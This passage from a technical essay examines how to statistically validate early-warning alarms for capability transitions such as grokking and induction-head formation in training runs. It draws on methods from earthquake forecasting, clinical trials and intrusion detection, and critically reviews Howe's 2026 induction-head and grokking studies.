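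The size of the gradient also takes little compute to measure. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, baseline window and threshold on their small networks. Only one, which used gradient size with a baseline of 5,000 steps, gave an early alarm in all 15 grokking runs and no false alarms in the 5 controls. This is unlikely to be chance, because there are 15,504 ways to choose 15 runs out of 20, so even 63 independent tries would produce a perfect split at most about 0.4% of the time. But with a baseline of 2,500 steps, the same measure raised false alarms in all five controls, and with 10,000 steps it caught only 3 of the 15 transitions. Mehendale and Chopra rightly call the result exploratory.

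A simple baseline can be hard to beat. *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) compared three forecasts of Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more over ten years. The simplest was a smoothed map of past earthquakes. Another was based on patterns in recent activity, and the third was the national hazard map, which includes information about known faults. Neither of these was significantly better than the smoothed map. For training runs, the equivalent baseline is a record of when earlier runs with similar settings gained the capability.

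### How long the alarm stays on

Counting runs doesn't measure how long people have to stay alert after an alarm. Earthquake forecasters have to account for this time. Kagan (2007) points out in *On earthquake predictability measurement* that earthquakes have no natural timescale comparable to the daily cycle of the weather. A forecaster can therefore catch every earthquake without a false alarm by making the alarms long enough.

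The Molchan diagram, named after the seismologist G. Molchan, deals with this by plotting two quantities against each other:

n = events missed ÷ all events

τ = time under alarm ÷ all monitored time

(This τ has nothing to do with Kendall's.) An alarm that never fires has τ = 0 and n = 1, and one that is always on has τ = 1 and n = 0. As *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) explains, random alarms fall on the straight line between these points, because alarms that cover 30% of the time catch about 30% of the events by luck. A useful alarm lies below the line. Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008), in *Earthquake Prediction*, describe a common measure of how far below:

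e = 1 − n − τ

It is 0 for random alarms and 1 for perfect ones.

Reporting only one number can hide important differences here too. *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* describes simulations in which alarms covering about 20% of the time caught about half of the large earthquakes (e = 0.30), while alarms covering only 2% of the time caught a quarter of them (e = 0.23). The second strategy has a lower e, but it catches 12.5 times as many earthquakes as random alarms covering the same amount of time, compared with 2.5 times for the first. Which is better depends on how burdensome it is to stay on alert.

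The diagram can quickly show when an alarm fires too early to be informative. In three of Xu's bracket-matching runs, the alarm came at step 200, thousands of steps before grokking. If it stays on until the network groks, it covers 14,200 of the 14,800 steps, or 96%. It misses none of the three events, so e = 0.04. Random alarms covering 96% of the steps would catch all three events about 88% of the time.

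Researchers can avoid permanent alarms by having each alarm lapse after a stated period. Suppose they monitor 100,000 steps of training that contain five events, and the indicator raises ten alarms that don't overlap. If each alarm lasts 1,000 steps, the alarms cover 10% of the time, and catching two events gives e = 1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.3. If each lasts 3,000 steps, they cover 30% of the time, and catching four events gives e = 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. The lapse period belongs in the registered rule, and the developer can use it to decide how long to stay alert.

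Monitored time includes the control runs, so a false alarm that lasts 4,000 steps counts for more than one that lasts 500. Wang and colleagues report how many controls raised an alarm but not when, so their published counts can't be plotted on the diagram.

Earthquake forecasters have also adapted the diagram to account for earthquakes being more common in some areas than others. They weight each area by its past activity, so an alarm in a more active area takes up more of the horizontal axis. Researchers could similarly weight each training step by how often earlier runs gained the capability around that step. An alarm that merely covered the usual period for grokking would then fall near the random line.

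### What each error costs

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a miss costs c times as much as a false alarm, the total cost of a rule is

cost = c × misses + false alarms.

The table applies this to the 17 test runs of Wang and colleagues, with two trivial alarms added.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost if c = 1 | Cost if c = 1.5 | Cost if c = 5 | Cost if c = 10 |
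|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 5 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 × baseline | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 18 | 33 |
| Main rule | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 11 | 16 |
| 5 × baseline | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Always alarm | 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, having no alarm is best. The main rule is best when a miss is between 1.5 and 5 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that, the rule with the lowest threshold is best, although it produces only one fewer false alarm than an alarm that is always on.

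The strictest rule is never the single best choice, however missed transitions and false alarms are weighted. Tossing a coin before each run to decide whether to use the main rule would do equally well, catching two transitions with three false alarms on average.

This loss calculation counts a warning of 142 steps as a full success. If a developer needs 500 steps to respond, only three of the main rule's hits come early enough, and the rule is better than no alarm only if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm. If the response takes 1,000 steps, a miss must be more than three times as bad, and if it takes 2,000, more than six times. The results also depend on the mix of runs, because false alarms would make up more of the total loss if fewer than 5 in 17 runs grokked.

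Molchan and Keilis-Borok give a version for alarms that switch on and off, with a penalty of α for each missed event and β for each unit of time under alarm. The strategy with the lowest total penalty is to raise the alarm whenever the current rate of events exceeds β ÷ α. If the penalty for missing a transition equals that for 2,000 steps on alert, the alarm should be on whenever the chance of a transition at the next step is above 1 in 2,000. This rule no longer holds if each switch has its own penalty, which Molchan and Keilis-Borok consider a sensible addition because it discourages false alarms.

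People who worry most about misses can point out that the capability may be dangerous, and that a developer who gets no warning may go on training the model, or let staff use it, without the right precautions. A false alarm might lead to only a few hours of extra testing. On this view, c could easily be 10 or more, and even 11 false alarms in 12 controls would be acceptable.

On the other hand, responding to an alarm can be expensive and can do harm. Pausing a large training run leaves costly computers idle, and staff who have seen several false alarms may ignore the next one. Wang and colleagues tried halving the learning rate whenever their alarm fired. One of the ten networks then failed to grok, whereas none failed when they halved the rate at a fixed or random step. Using the alarm also brought no reliable gain in speed. A miss may also matter less if the developer tests every checkpoint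 for the capability anyway, because those tests would find it soon after it appeared.

Both arguments can be right, because they assume different responses to an alarm. If an alarm only triggers an extra test, and that is a tenth as bad as a miss, the lowest threshold in the table is best. If it pauses the whole run, and that is about as bad as a miss, none of the three rules is worth using. Developers could therefore set a low threshold for extra tests and a much higher one for a pause. Researchers can help by publishing results for several thresholds.

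### A minimum report

Every rate needs a clear denominator. The false-alarm rate of the main rule is 6 of 12 controls, or 50%. Weather forecasters usually give a false alarm ratio instead, which is the share of warnings that are false. The main rule raised 11 alarms, counting the late one, so its ratio is 6 of 11, or 55%. The two figures are close here, but they can be far apart when transitions are rare.

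The table lists the least that a report should contain, with the results of the main rule as an example.

| Item | Main rule of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Test runs | 5 that grokked and 12 that did not within 6,000 steps, with early generalisers left out |
| Alarm rule | Above 10 times baseline in two windows in a row |
| Detection | 4 of 5 |
| False alarms | 6 of 12 |
| Lead for every event | About 2,426, 1,562, 574 and 142 steps, and one alarm 226 steps late |
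| Events with at least 500 steps of warning | 3 of 5 |
| Test accuracy at each alarm | Not reported |
| Share of monitored time under alarm | Not reported |
| Other thresholds | 5 of 5 with 11 false alarms, and 2 of 5 with 3 |
| Other sets of runs | 0 of 5 with no false alarms in 11 controls |
| Ranking of whole runs | 56 of 60 pairs in the right order (area 0.93) |
| Simple baseline | Weight size caught 0 of 4 where the indicator caught 3, with thresholds set on other runs |
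| Cost at which the alarm is worth having | A miss must cost more than 1.5 false alarms, or more than 3 if the response takes 1,000 steps |

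## How many runs are needed, and what an alarm means when transitions are rare

Wang and colleagues' main rule caught 4 of 5 transitions and raised false alarms in 6 of 12 control runs. With so few runs, both rates could be far from what they would be over thousands of runs. Even if researchers knew both rates exactly, most alarms could still be false if the capability rarely appears.

### When every control run stays silent

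Suppose an alarm has a false-alarm rate of p, and a researcher tests it on n independent control runs. Each run stays silent with probability 1 − p, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, at least one control would have raised an alarm more than 95% of the time.

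| Control runs, all silent | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 33 | 8.7% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Xu's arithmetic experiment had six controls. Even if none of them had raised an alarm, the true rate of false alarms could have been as high as 39%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, use the same formula to plan small drug trials. Up to 31% of patients who receive the cancer drug cisplatin lose some hearing. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, but they are still far from showing that the combination is harmless.

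For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this approximation in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

Requiring all 59 controls to stay silent is strict, because a good indicator can fail by chance. If the true false-alarm rate is 1%, all 59 controls stay silent only 55% of the time. Researchers can allow a few false alarms by training more controls, as long as they fix the number allowed in advance.

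| False alarms allowed | Controls needed to show a rate below 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% |

The closer the true rate is to the limit, the more runs it takes to tell them apart. Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth (2019), in *How many to sample?*, tested whether the death rate among sheep on export ships was below a 2% standard. Of 9,540 sheep, 167 died, or 1.8%. Even with that many animals, the p-value was 0.042, just below the usual 0.05 cutoff.

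### Intervals for 4 of 5 and 6 of 12

When some alarms fire, the usual choice is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. For 4 hits in 5 runs, the 95% interval is 28% to 99.5%. The lower end is the detection rate at which 4 or more hits would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer hits would occur 2.5% of the time. For 6 false alarms in 12 controls, the 95% interval is 21% to 79%.

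These counts therefore can't rule out a detection rate of a third or a false-alarm rate of three quarters. Hampton and colleagues point out that exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary, but the Wilson interval, a common alternative, still runs from 25% to 75% for 6 of 12.

Both methods assume independent runs, but the 12 controls may have come from four seeds at three settings each. If the outcomes of runs that share a seed have a correlation of ρ, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent controls is

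12 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 this is 6, and the exact interval for 3 of 6 is 12% to 88%.

### Why checkpoints don't count as runs

A control run with no alarm counts as one observation, even if it has 300 checkpoints. The upper limit on the false-alarm rate is then 95%, whereas 300 control runs without an alarm would put it below 1%. The seed may have produced an unusually quiet network, and measuring that network more often can't show how other networks behave.

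Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with ten measurements on each of two rats. Treating them as 20 independent values gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2 for the population average, which excludes the true value of 50. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives an interval of −46 to 119, because two rats are a very small sample of the population.

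The mistake is common. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, examined 200 studies that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. Only 22% clearly used the right sample size, and 46% had pseudoreplication. They advise counting the units that the experimenter randomised, which in a training experiment are usually the seeds.

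Early-warning studies collect so many readings that it is especially easy to overestimate how many independent cases they have. Proverbio and colleagues had temperatures taken every 20 minutes, but from only ten beehives, five of which collapsed. Their best indicator, a falling average temperature, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.66. With five hives in each group, an indicator unrelated to collapse would do at least that well more than a fifth of the time. In the plankton study by O'Brien and colleagues, the 242 series without a transition came from only nine lakes, and species in the same lake share its weather and nutrients.

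The right unit also depends on the claim. Lazic and colleagues note that testing many animals from one outbred strain and one inbred strain cannot show that outbred mice are smarter than inbred mice. Similarly, running a thousand seeds on addition modulo 97 would give a very precise false-alarm rate for that task, but testing a claim about grokking in general requires many tasks.

### How pooling hides a failure

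Suppose a researcher tests an alarm on 90 ordinary controls and 10 hard ones, and it fires in none of the ordinary controls and 5 of the hard ones. The false-alarm rate for the hard controls is 50%, with an exact interval of 19% to 81%. Pooling all 100 controls gives a rate of 5%, with an exact interval of 2% to 11%, which looks low and precise.

The pooled interval would be correct for future runs if a tenth of them resembled the hard controls. But the researcher chose that proportion, and nobody knows the proportion in real use.

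Pooling can also exaggerate a success. Howe reports that a rule combining two signals raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, which gives an upper limit of 8.7% on its false-alarm rate. Only 10 of those runs were hard controls, so the limit for hard controls is 26%.

### How often an alarm is right

A developer who has just received an alarm needs to know how likely the capability is to appear. Treating the detection rate as the answer would be the prosecutor's fallacy again. Proverbio and colleagues use Bayes' rule to separate the two. If b is the base rate (the share of runs in which the capability appears), D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

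chance that an alarm is right = bD ÷ (bD + (1 − b)F)

The top of the fraction is the share of all runs with a correct alarm, and the bottom is the share with any alarm. The table shows the rule applied to 1,000 runs, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Runs that gain the capability | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | Chance of a transition if there is no alarm |
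|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 25 | 94% | 17% |
| 290 (29%) | 232 | 36 | 87% | 8% |
| 50 (5%) | 40 | 48 | 46% | 1.1% |
| 10 (1%) | 8 | 50 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.8 | 50 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Every row uses the same indicator. An alarm multiplies the odds of a transition by D ÷ F, which is 16 here, so it is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than 1 run in 17 gains the capability. With the D of 80% and F of 50% that Wang and colleagues measured, an alarm multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which would raise a 1% chance of a transition to 1.6%.

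A test set in which half the runs gain the capability suits estimating D and F, because D needs many runs that gain it and F needs many that don't. But the share of alarms that are correct in such a set overstates how reliable an alarm is when transitions are rare. Here that share would be 94%, but if 1% of runs gained the capability, the same alarm would be right only 14% of the time.

Balanced scores can also lead to a poor choice of threshold. *Foresight* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots, chose its operating point by balanced accuracy, which is the average of D and 1 − F. By that measure, 95% detection with 15% false alarms (0.90) scores higher than 80% detection with 5% false alarms (0.875). At a base rate of 1%, though, only 6% of the alarms from the higher-scoring option would be correct.

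A 14% chance of a real transition can still justify a response that takes little effort, such as an extra test, even though the test would be unnecessary about six times out of seven.

Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate matters most when transitions are rare. Thirty-three control runs with no alarms are compatible with a false-alarm rate of zero, which would make every alarm right, but also with a rate of 8.7%. At that rate, with 80% detection and a 1% base rate, only 8.5% of alarms would be right. Under the same assumptions, the false-alarm rate must be below 0.81% for at least half of alarms to be right. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes 370 control runs with no alarms.

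Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that putting the upper limit into Bayes' rule as a precaution can backfire. A pessimistic false-alarm rate makes a real alarm look less credible, so a developer might ignore it. Winkler and colleagues recommend using the full range of plausible rates. If the researcher starts by treating every false-alarm rate as equally likely, 33 silent controls give an average estimate of 1 in 35, or 2.9%. An alarm then has a 22% chance of being right, compared with 8.5% when the upper limit is used.

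### The unit behind a false-alarm rate

Transitions can be rare even when a capability is certain to appear. If it appears once in every run of 100,000 steps, the base rate is 100% per run but 1% per 1,000 steps. A developer who wants to know whether the capability will appear in the next 1,000 steps needs the 1% figure, along with detection and false-alarm rates per 1,000 steps.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, shows how much the unit matters in computer security. A small network produces a million log records a day, of which perhaps 20 come from two real break-ins. Even if a detector flags all 20, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 harmless records means that only 2% of its alarms are correct. At 1 in 100,000, about two thirds are correct. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore a detector that was usually wrong.

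The unit of a false-alarm rate matters just as much in training runs. Suppose an alarm fires falsely at random, on average once every 200,000 steps, and the program checks it every 100 steps. Its false-alarm rate is then 0.05% per check, about 5% per 10,000-step run, and 5 per million steps. In a run of a million steps, a false alarm is almost certain (99.3%). Readers therefore can't interpret a reported rate of "5%" without knowing the length of the run.

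Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, raised an alarm when a combined indicator rose one standard deviation above its normal level. If readings followed a bell curve, a single reading would do this by chance 16% of the time, but the experiment's false-positive rate was above 50%. At two standard deviations, the rate was about 10%, compared with 2.3% for a single reading. Checking the indicator repeatedly may partly explain these higher rates.

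### Watching many indicators at once

Monitoring several indicators adds up in the same way. With 20 independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate per run, the chance that at least one of them raises a false alarm is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

Real indicators often rise together because many of them follow the size of the weights or the learning rate. If all 20 raised false alarms in exactly the same runs, the combined false-alarm rate would be only 5%. The true rate usually lies between 5% and the rate for independent indicators.

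The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of indicators. Each indicator may then raise false alarms in 0.25% of runs, and the overall rate stays below 5% however the indicators are related. But confirming a rate of 0.25% for even one indicator takes 1,197 control runs without an alarm.

Treating the whole set of indicators as one alarm, which fires when any indicator does, takes far fewer runs. The researcher counts the control runs that set off this combined alarm, so 59 control runs without an alarm are again enough to show a false-alarm rate below 5%. The count already accounts for any tendency of the indicators to rise together.

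Another option is to raise an alarm only when two indicators agree. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) compared this rule on robots with one that raised an alarm when either of two signals was high. The either-signal rule caught every failure but gave very frequent false alarms. Requiring both signals still caught 91% of failures, with far fewer false alarms. Requiring agreement helps more when the indicators err in different runs. If two indicators each have a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will raise false alarms in only 0.25% of runs, but if they respond to the same harmless change, that figure could stay close to 5%.

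### Setting one threshold for a whole run

Researchers who monitor robots have a method for controlling false alarms over a complete task, and it carries over to training runs. *Foresight* gives the formulas. For training runs, the steps would be:

1. Use a few control runs to calculate the indicator's average, μ_t, and its typical spread, σ_t, at each training step t.
2. In each of the remaining calibration controls, find the largest standardised rise, R = the maximum over all steps of (indicator − μ_t) ÷ σ_t.
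3. Choose a cut-off q from these values of R.
4. Raise an alarm when the indicator first exceeds μ_t + qσ_t.

The alarm fires in a control run only if that run's R is above q, so each run contributes one number, however many checks it contains. The threshold also follows the average control run, so if the indicator normally rises while the learning rate warms up, the threshold rises too.

With 19 calibration controls, q can be set to the largest R. A new control is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19 and raising a false alarm. As *SAFE* (2025) explains, this 5% limit covers an alarm at any time during the run. Thresholds that treat each step separately, without taking the maximum, produce more false alarms.

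The same reasoning can limit missed events. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, applied it to a system that warns drivers. They needed only about 1/ε examples to keep the miss rate below ε, or about 20 for 5%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the lowest miss rate the method can guarantee with N examples is exactly 1/(N + 1).

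Nineteen controls give a weaker guarantee than 59. With 19, the 5% false-alarm rate is an average over many laboratories that each calibrate their own threshold. By the formula from Tong and colleagues, if one laboratory sets its threshold at the highest of 19 controls, there is a 38% chance that its true false-alarm rate is above 5%. With 59 controls, that chance is just under 5%.

Both promises hold only if the new runs come from the same population as the calibration runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) states that this is only approximately true when a robot faces a new task. *ReAP* (2026), whose version of the method has no exact guarantee, also measures the false-alarm rate on separate runs. Researchers who monitor training should measure it on separate runs too whenever they change the task, the network or the learning rate.

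### A plan for 100 small runs

Suppose a laboratory can train 100 small networks, nearly all ordinary runs gain the capability, and the researchers know how to build hard controls. They could divide the runs like this:

| Group | Runs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 4 ordinary runs and 5 hard controls | Choose the indicator, find mistakes in the program, and calculate μ_t and σ_t |
| Calibration | 59 hard controls | Set q at the highest R |
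| Test for detection | 22 ordinary runs | Count hits and measure lead times |
| Test for other false alarms | 10 ordinary controls | Check that the alarm also stays silent when the precursor doesn't form |

Most of the runs go to calibration because calibration limits false alarms. If the researchers set the threshold on 19 controls and kept 59 for testing, they would have only a 24% chance of seeing no false alarms in the test. That result requires the highest R among the 78 runs to fall among the 19, and it is equally likely to fall in any run. Calibrating on all 59 gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate for hard controls is below 5%, without requiring a test with no false alarms. The resulting threshold is high, so some transitions may be missed.

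If the alarm missed at most one of 22 ordinary runs, we could be 95% confident that its detection rate was above 80%. If it caught 18 of the 22, the interval for that rate would be 60% to 95%. If the alarm stayed silent in all ten ordinary controls, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate would still be 26%, so ten controls can expose a serious fault but can't establish that the rate is low.

Every run within a group needs its own seed, but the 10 ordinary controls can share seeds with 10 of the 22 ordinary test runs. If only 86% of ordinary runs gain the capability, as in one of Ootani's experiments, the laboratory needs about 26 runs to get 22 events and has to take the extra four runs from elsewhere.

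A laboratory testing a published rule with a fixed threshold doesn't need to calibrate it, so it can use the 59 hard controls as test runs. If none of them produces a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is 5%. One false alarm raises that limit to 7.8%.

If everything goes well, the laboratory results can support a claim that the detection rate is above 80% and the false-alarm rate in hard controls is below 5%. At a base rate of 1%, an alarm with rates of exactly 80% and 5% would be right 14% of the time. Supporting a figure of 50% would take the 370 silent controls calculated above. At Ootani's 67 seconds per run, training them one after another would take about seven hours, so there is no need to limit tests on the smallest networks to 100 runs.

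## A full validation examined: forecasting induction heads in 2026

Gunner Howe's 2026 single-author study of induction heads comes close to carrying out such a plan. Howe trained 118 small language models on one graphics card and prevented induction heads from forming in 33 of them, the blocked runs. Howe also tried to forecast grokking on 466 other runs, mostly without success, and published the failures alongside the results that held up.

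### Why an earlier head might give a warning

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides their joint mechanism into five steps. Howe's indicator measures attention to the previous token, which is only the first of these steps, so a network could complete it and never get any further.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found independent evidence for this order in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They followed a two-layer model with about 3 million parameters as it trained on real text. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then common longer phrases. Previous-token heads formed next, and induction heads after them. Training runs with other seeds went through similar stages.

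The earlier head also seems to be part of the cause. Olsson and colleagues changed the attention calculation to include the previous-token step from the start. The induction mechanism could then form in one layer instead of the usual two (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

### Thirty runs that differed only in their seeds

Howe's main experiment used 30 two-layer networks with identical settings, trained on an artificial language. The alarm was the first measurement at which attention to the previous token passed a fixed level. It came before the event in all 30 runs, with a median lead of 975 steps, or about 15% of the way to the event.

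Howe measured how well the alarms predicted the order of the events with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of runs, and d is the difference between a run's place in the order of alarms and its place in the order of events. The coefficient is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Howe found 0.977. With 30 runs, the squared differences then add up to about 103, so a typical run's place differed by about two between the orders.

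A threshold on the training loss gave the same correlation, but its median lead was only 50 steps. Howe concludes that the loss curve can be used to rank the runs but gives no useful lead. That is a fair reading as long as loss thresholds that fire earlier rank the runs less well.

A constant is another natural baseline, because induction heads form at a fairly predictable point. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of training steps this takes:

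steps = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 steps. Model size made no significant difference, and three seeds gave very similar results.

If the seed barely changes when the event happens, an alarm is unnecessary, because the last run's event step is a good forecast for the next one. Howe registered a minimum spread between seeds, presumably for this reason, and the 30 runs exceeded it by only 0.01. Their events ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400, which leaves some variation to forecast, but not much.

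### Controls in which the precursor had no use

Howe's ordinary controls were networks trained on text without repeated sequences and networks with only one layer. The alarm fired in none of the first ten.

This result is less impressive than it looks. In the language that Howe used for the main experiment, each token depends only on the one before it, so a network needs only the current token to predict the next. Looking one token further back helps only as part of the induction mechanism. If the text contains no repeats, training doesn't favor a previous-token head, and the alarm has nothing to detect. The controls do show that the head doesn't form by itself.

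For the hard controls, Howe designed a language in which the next token depends on the last two. Suppose B is usually followed by C if A came before it, and by E if D came before it. A network has to use the token before B to predict well, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. Howe trained ten networks on this kind of language with induction blocked, and the alarm fired in all ten.

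Real text is probably more like the harder language. The word after "and" is likely to be "pepper" if the word before "and" was "salt", and "white" if it was "black". A network trained on English therefore benefits from attending to the previous word whether or not it goes on to form induction heads. The simple rule's false-alarm rate on English text could be much closer to 10 in 10 than to 0 in 10.

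Howe recommends combining two signals because each gives false alarms in some circumstances when used alone. The new rule raises an alarm only if the previous-token head has formed and, at the same measurement, a graded test of the network's behaviour shows progress. It gave no alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs, including the ten hard controls. Among the networks that did learn to continue sequences in the harder language, its alarms came in the same order as the events (ρ = 1.000).

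Only the ten hard controls test the weakness the new rule is meant to fix, so the relevant upper limit on its false-alarm rate is 26%. Howe also describes the combined rule as a repair prompted by this experiment. If the same runs were used to find the old rule's fault and to score the new rule, they are calibration runs, and the new rule still needs a test on fresh hard controls.

The combined rule could also have lost some of its lead, since half of it measures the early stages of the capability itself. Howe's later analysis of 80 runs, which covers both languages, makes a large loss unlikely. No alarm came later than 89.8% of the way to the event.

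### Blind tests, and the change that broke the forecast

Developers can't use a ranking to predict when the capability will appear, so Howe also turned each alarm into a forecast interval. The original version added a fixed number of steps to the alarm step, with a margin that Howe set on calibration runs. Howe then froze the rule and trained new networks at two settings not used in any earlier run. Another blind test later used a different kind of interval.

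| Test | Forecast | Correct intervals | Lowest true success rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds at the original setting, not blind | Alarm plus a fixed number of steps | 15 of 15 | 82% |
| New setting, blind | Alarm plus a fixed number of steps | 10 of 10 | 74% |
| Another new setting, blind | Alarm plus a fixed number of steps | 9 of 10 | 61% |
| New learning rate, blind | Alarm step times 1.11 to 1.36 | 5 of 5 | 55% |

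Adding up the blind tests to get 24 of 25 would be misleading, because they test two different forecasts, one of which no longer stands.

The fixed offset failed when Howe tested what determines the gap between alarm and event. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. A gap of 975 steps would grow to about 2,200 or 2,300, so a forecast that still added 975 would be more than 1,200 steps too early.

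According to Howe, the fixed offset had passed two blind tests because the changes in those tests happened to leave the timing of the transition about the same. Both tests were run honestly, but blinding and registration can't prevent this problem. They protect against choosing a rule after seeing the results, and the weakness here was in the choice of settings. A test of whether a forecast holds under new settings should include at least one change that shifts the timing of the event a lot.

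Howe then found that the alarm came at a similar fraction of the way to the event in all 80 runs, with a median of 84.3%, although the slowest events took about three times as many steps as the fastest. These 80 runs, the five in the last blind test and the 33 blocked runs add up to 118, so Howe seems to have left no scored run out of the pattern. Nobody knows why the fraction is so stable. Howe hypothesizes that different structures compete for the network's training signal.

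### How much the interval tells a developer

Under the new rule, an alarm at step 5,000 means that the event should come between steps 5,550 and 6,800, so the developer should have 550 to 1,800 steps of warning.

At the original setting, alarms at 84.3% of the way to the event would come between about steps 4,760 and 6,240, with forecast intervals roughly 1,200 to 1,600 steps wide. But all 30 events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so forecasting that same 1,750-step range for every run, without using the alarm, would have been right all 30 times with an interval only slightly wider. That range was chosen in hindsight, but the event in a new seed would fall outside it only about 2 times in 31.

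The alarm is more useful when combined with this record. An alarm at step 5,000 rules out everything after step 6,800 and leaves a range of 1,150 steps. An alarm at step 6,200 rules out everything before about step 6,880 and leaves a range of about 520 steps.

The interval is wide because it in effect covers every result Howe had seen, across two languages and many settings. In those 80 runs, the alarm came between 73.9% and 89.8% of the way to the event, so the event came at 1.11 to 1.35 times the alarm step. The middle half of the runs lay between 82.5% and 86.5%, which would give an interval of only about 300 steps. In the last blind test, the events came at 1.160 to 1.226 times the alarm step, well inside the limits. A laboratory that keeps to one setting could probably calibrate a much narrower interval, because the alarms already put the 30 runs almost in the right order.

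The proportional rule is most useful when the settings change, because earlier runs are a poor guide in that case. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that halving the batch size delays induction heads by a factor of 2^0.37, or about 1.3. In Howe's networks, halving it probably delayed them by a factor of a little over 2, assuming the alarm came at its usual fraction of the way to their formation. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, so it can't predict the effect of halving the learning rate. Refitting the formula to Howe's artificial language may improve its predictions, since Aoyama and colleagues expect vocabulary size to affect the timing. An alarm based on the run's own progress doesn't need refitting for each change, at least within the range that Howe tested.

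### What failed on grokking

The grokking experiments went much worse, and they show what Howe's scoring can do to a claim that looks secure.

Many of the 466 runs come from experiments that Howe had already published. In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained 95 networks on addition modulo 97, in most cases with an extra loss term that pushes the network to represent questions in the same group similarly. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 networks grokked when the grouped questions had the same answer, compared with none of 20 when the groups were random.

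The paper reports that internal structure formed before generalisation, and predicted it, in all 95 runs. The test, given in a footnote, was that any network that grokked must first have crossed a low threshold on one of two measures of structure. One measure was the share of the embeddings' pattern in the eight strongest frequencies, with a threshold of 0.45. But 44 of the 95 networks never grokked, so they passed the test automatically. The result is therefore a detection rate of 51 out of 51.

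The footnote also states that no network passed 0.8 on the frequency measure without grokking. This is evidence about false alarms at that threshold, but the indicator was less reliable at 0.45. Howe mentions a run that had reached 0.54 by the end of training while its test accuracy was still 28%. Its accuracy was still climbing, so the run is censored and the alarm might eventually have proved right. To support a claim of early warning, a single threshold has to catch the transitions, raise no alarms in the controls and leave some lead time.

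When Howe later applied that standard to grokking on arithmetic, no indicator passed, because the hard controls gave stronger signals than the networks that were about to grok.

One indicator, a label-free probe that needed no correct answers, seemed to avoid this problem until a follow-up showed that it was detecting the change to the training. In the earlier experiments, the extra loss term roughly doubled or tripled the total size of the weights, whether the groups were correct or random. A probe that responds to the size or shape of a network's internal activity could detect that change whether or not the network was going to generalise.

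Some of the interventions also blocked the transition less reliably than they appeared to. In 188 further runs, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) tried groups based on the size of the numbers. Only 1 of 15 networks grokked, but several of the others had reached substantial accuracy when training ended, and Howe describes the transition as delayed far beyond the training budget. Such runs make poor controls because they are censored, meaning that training stopped before the transition could be observed.

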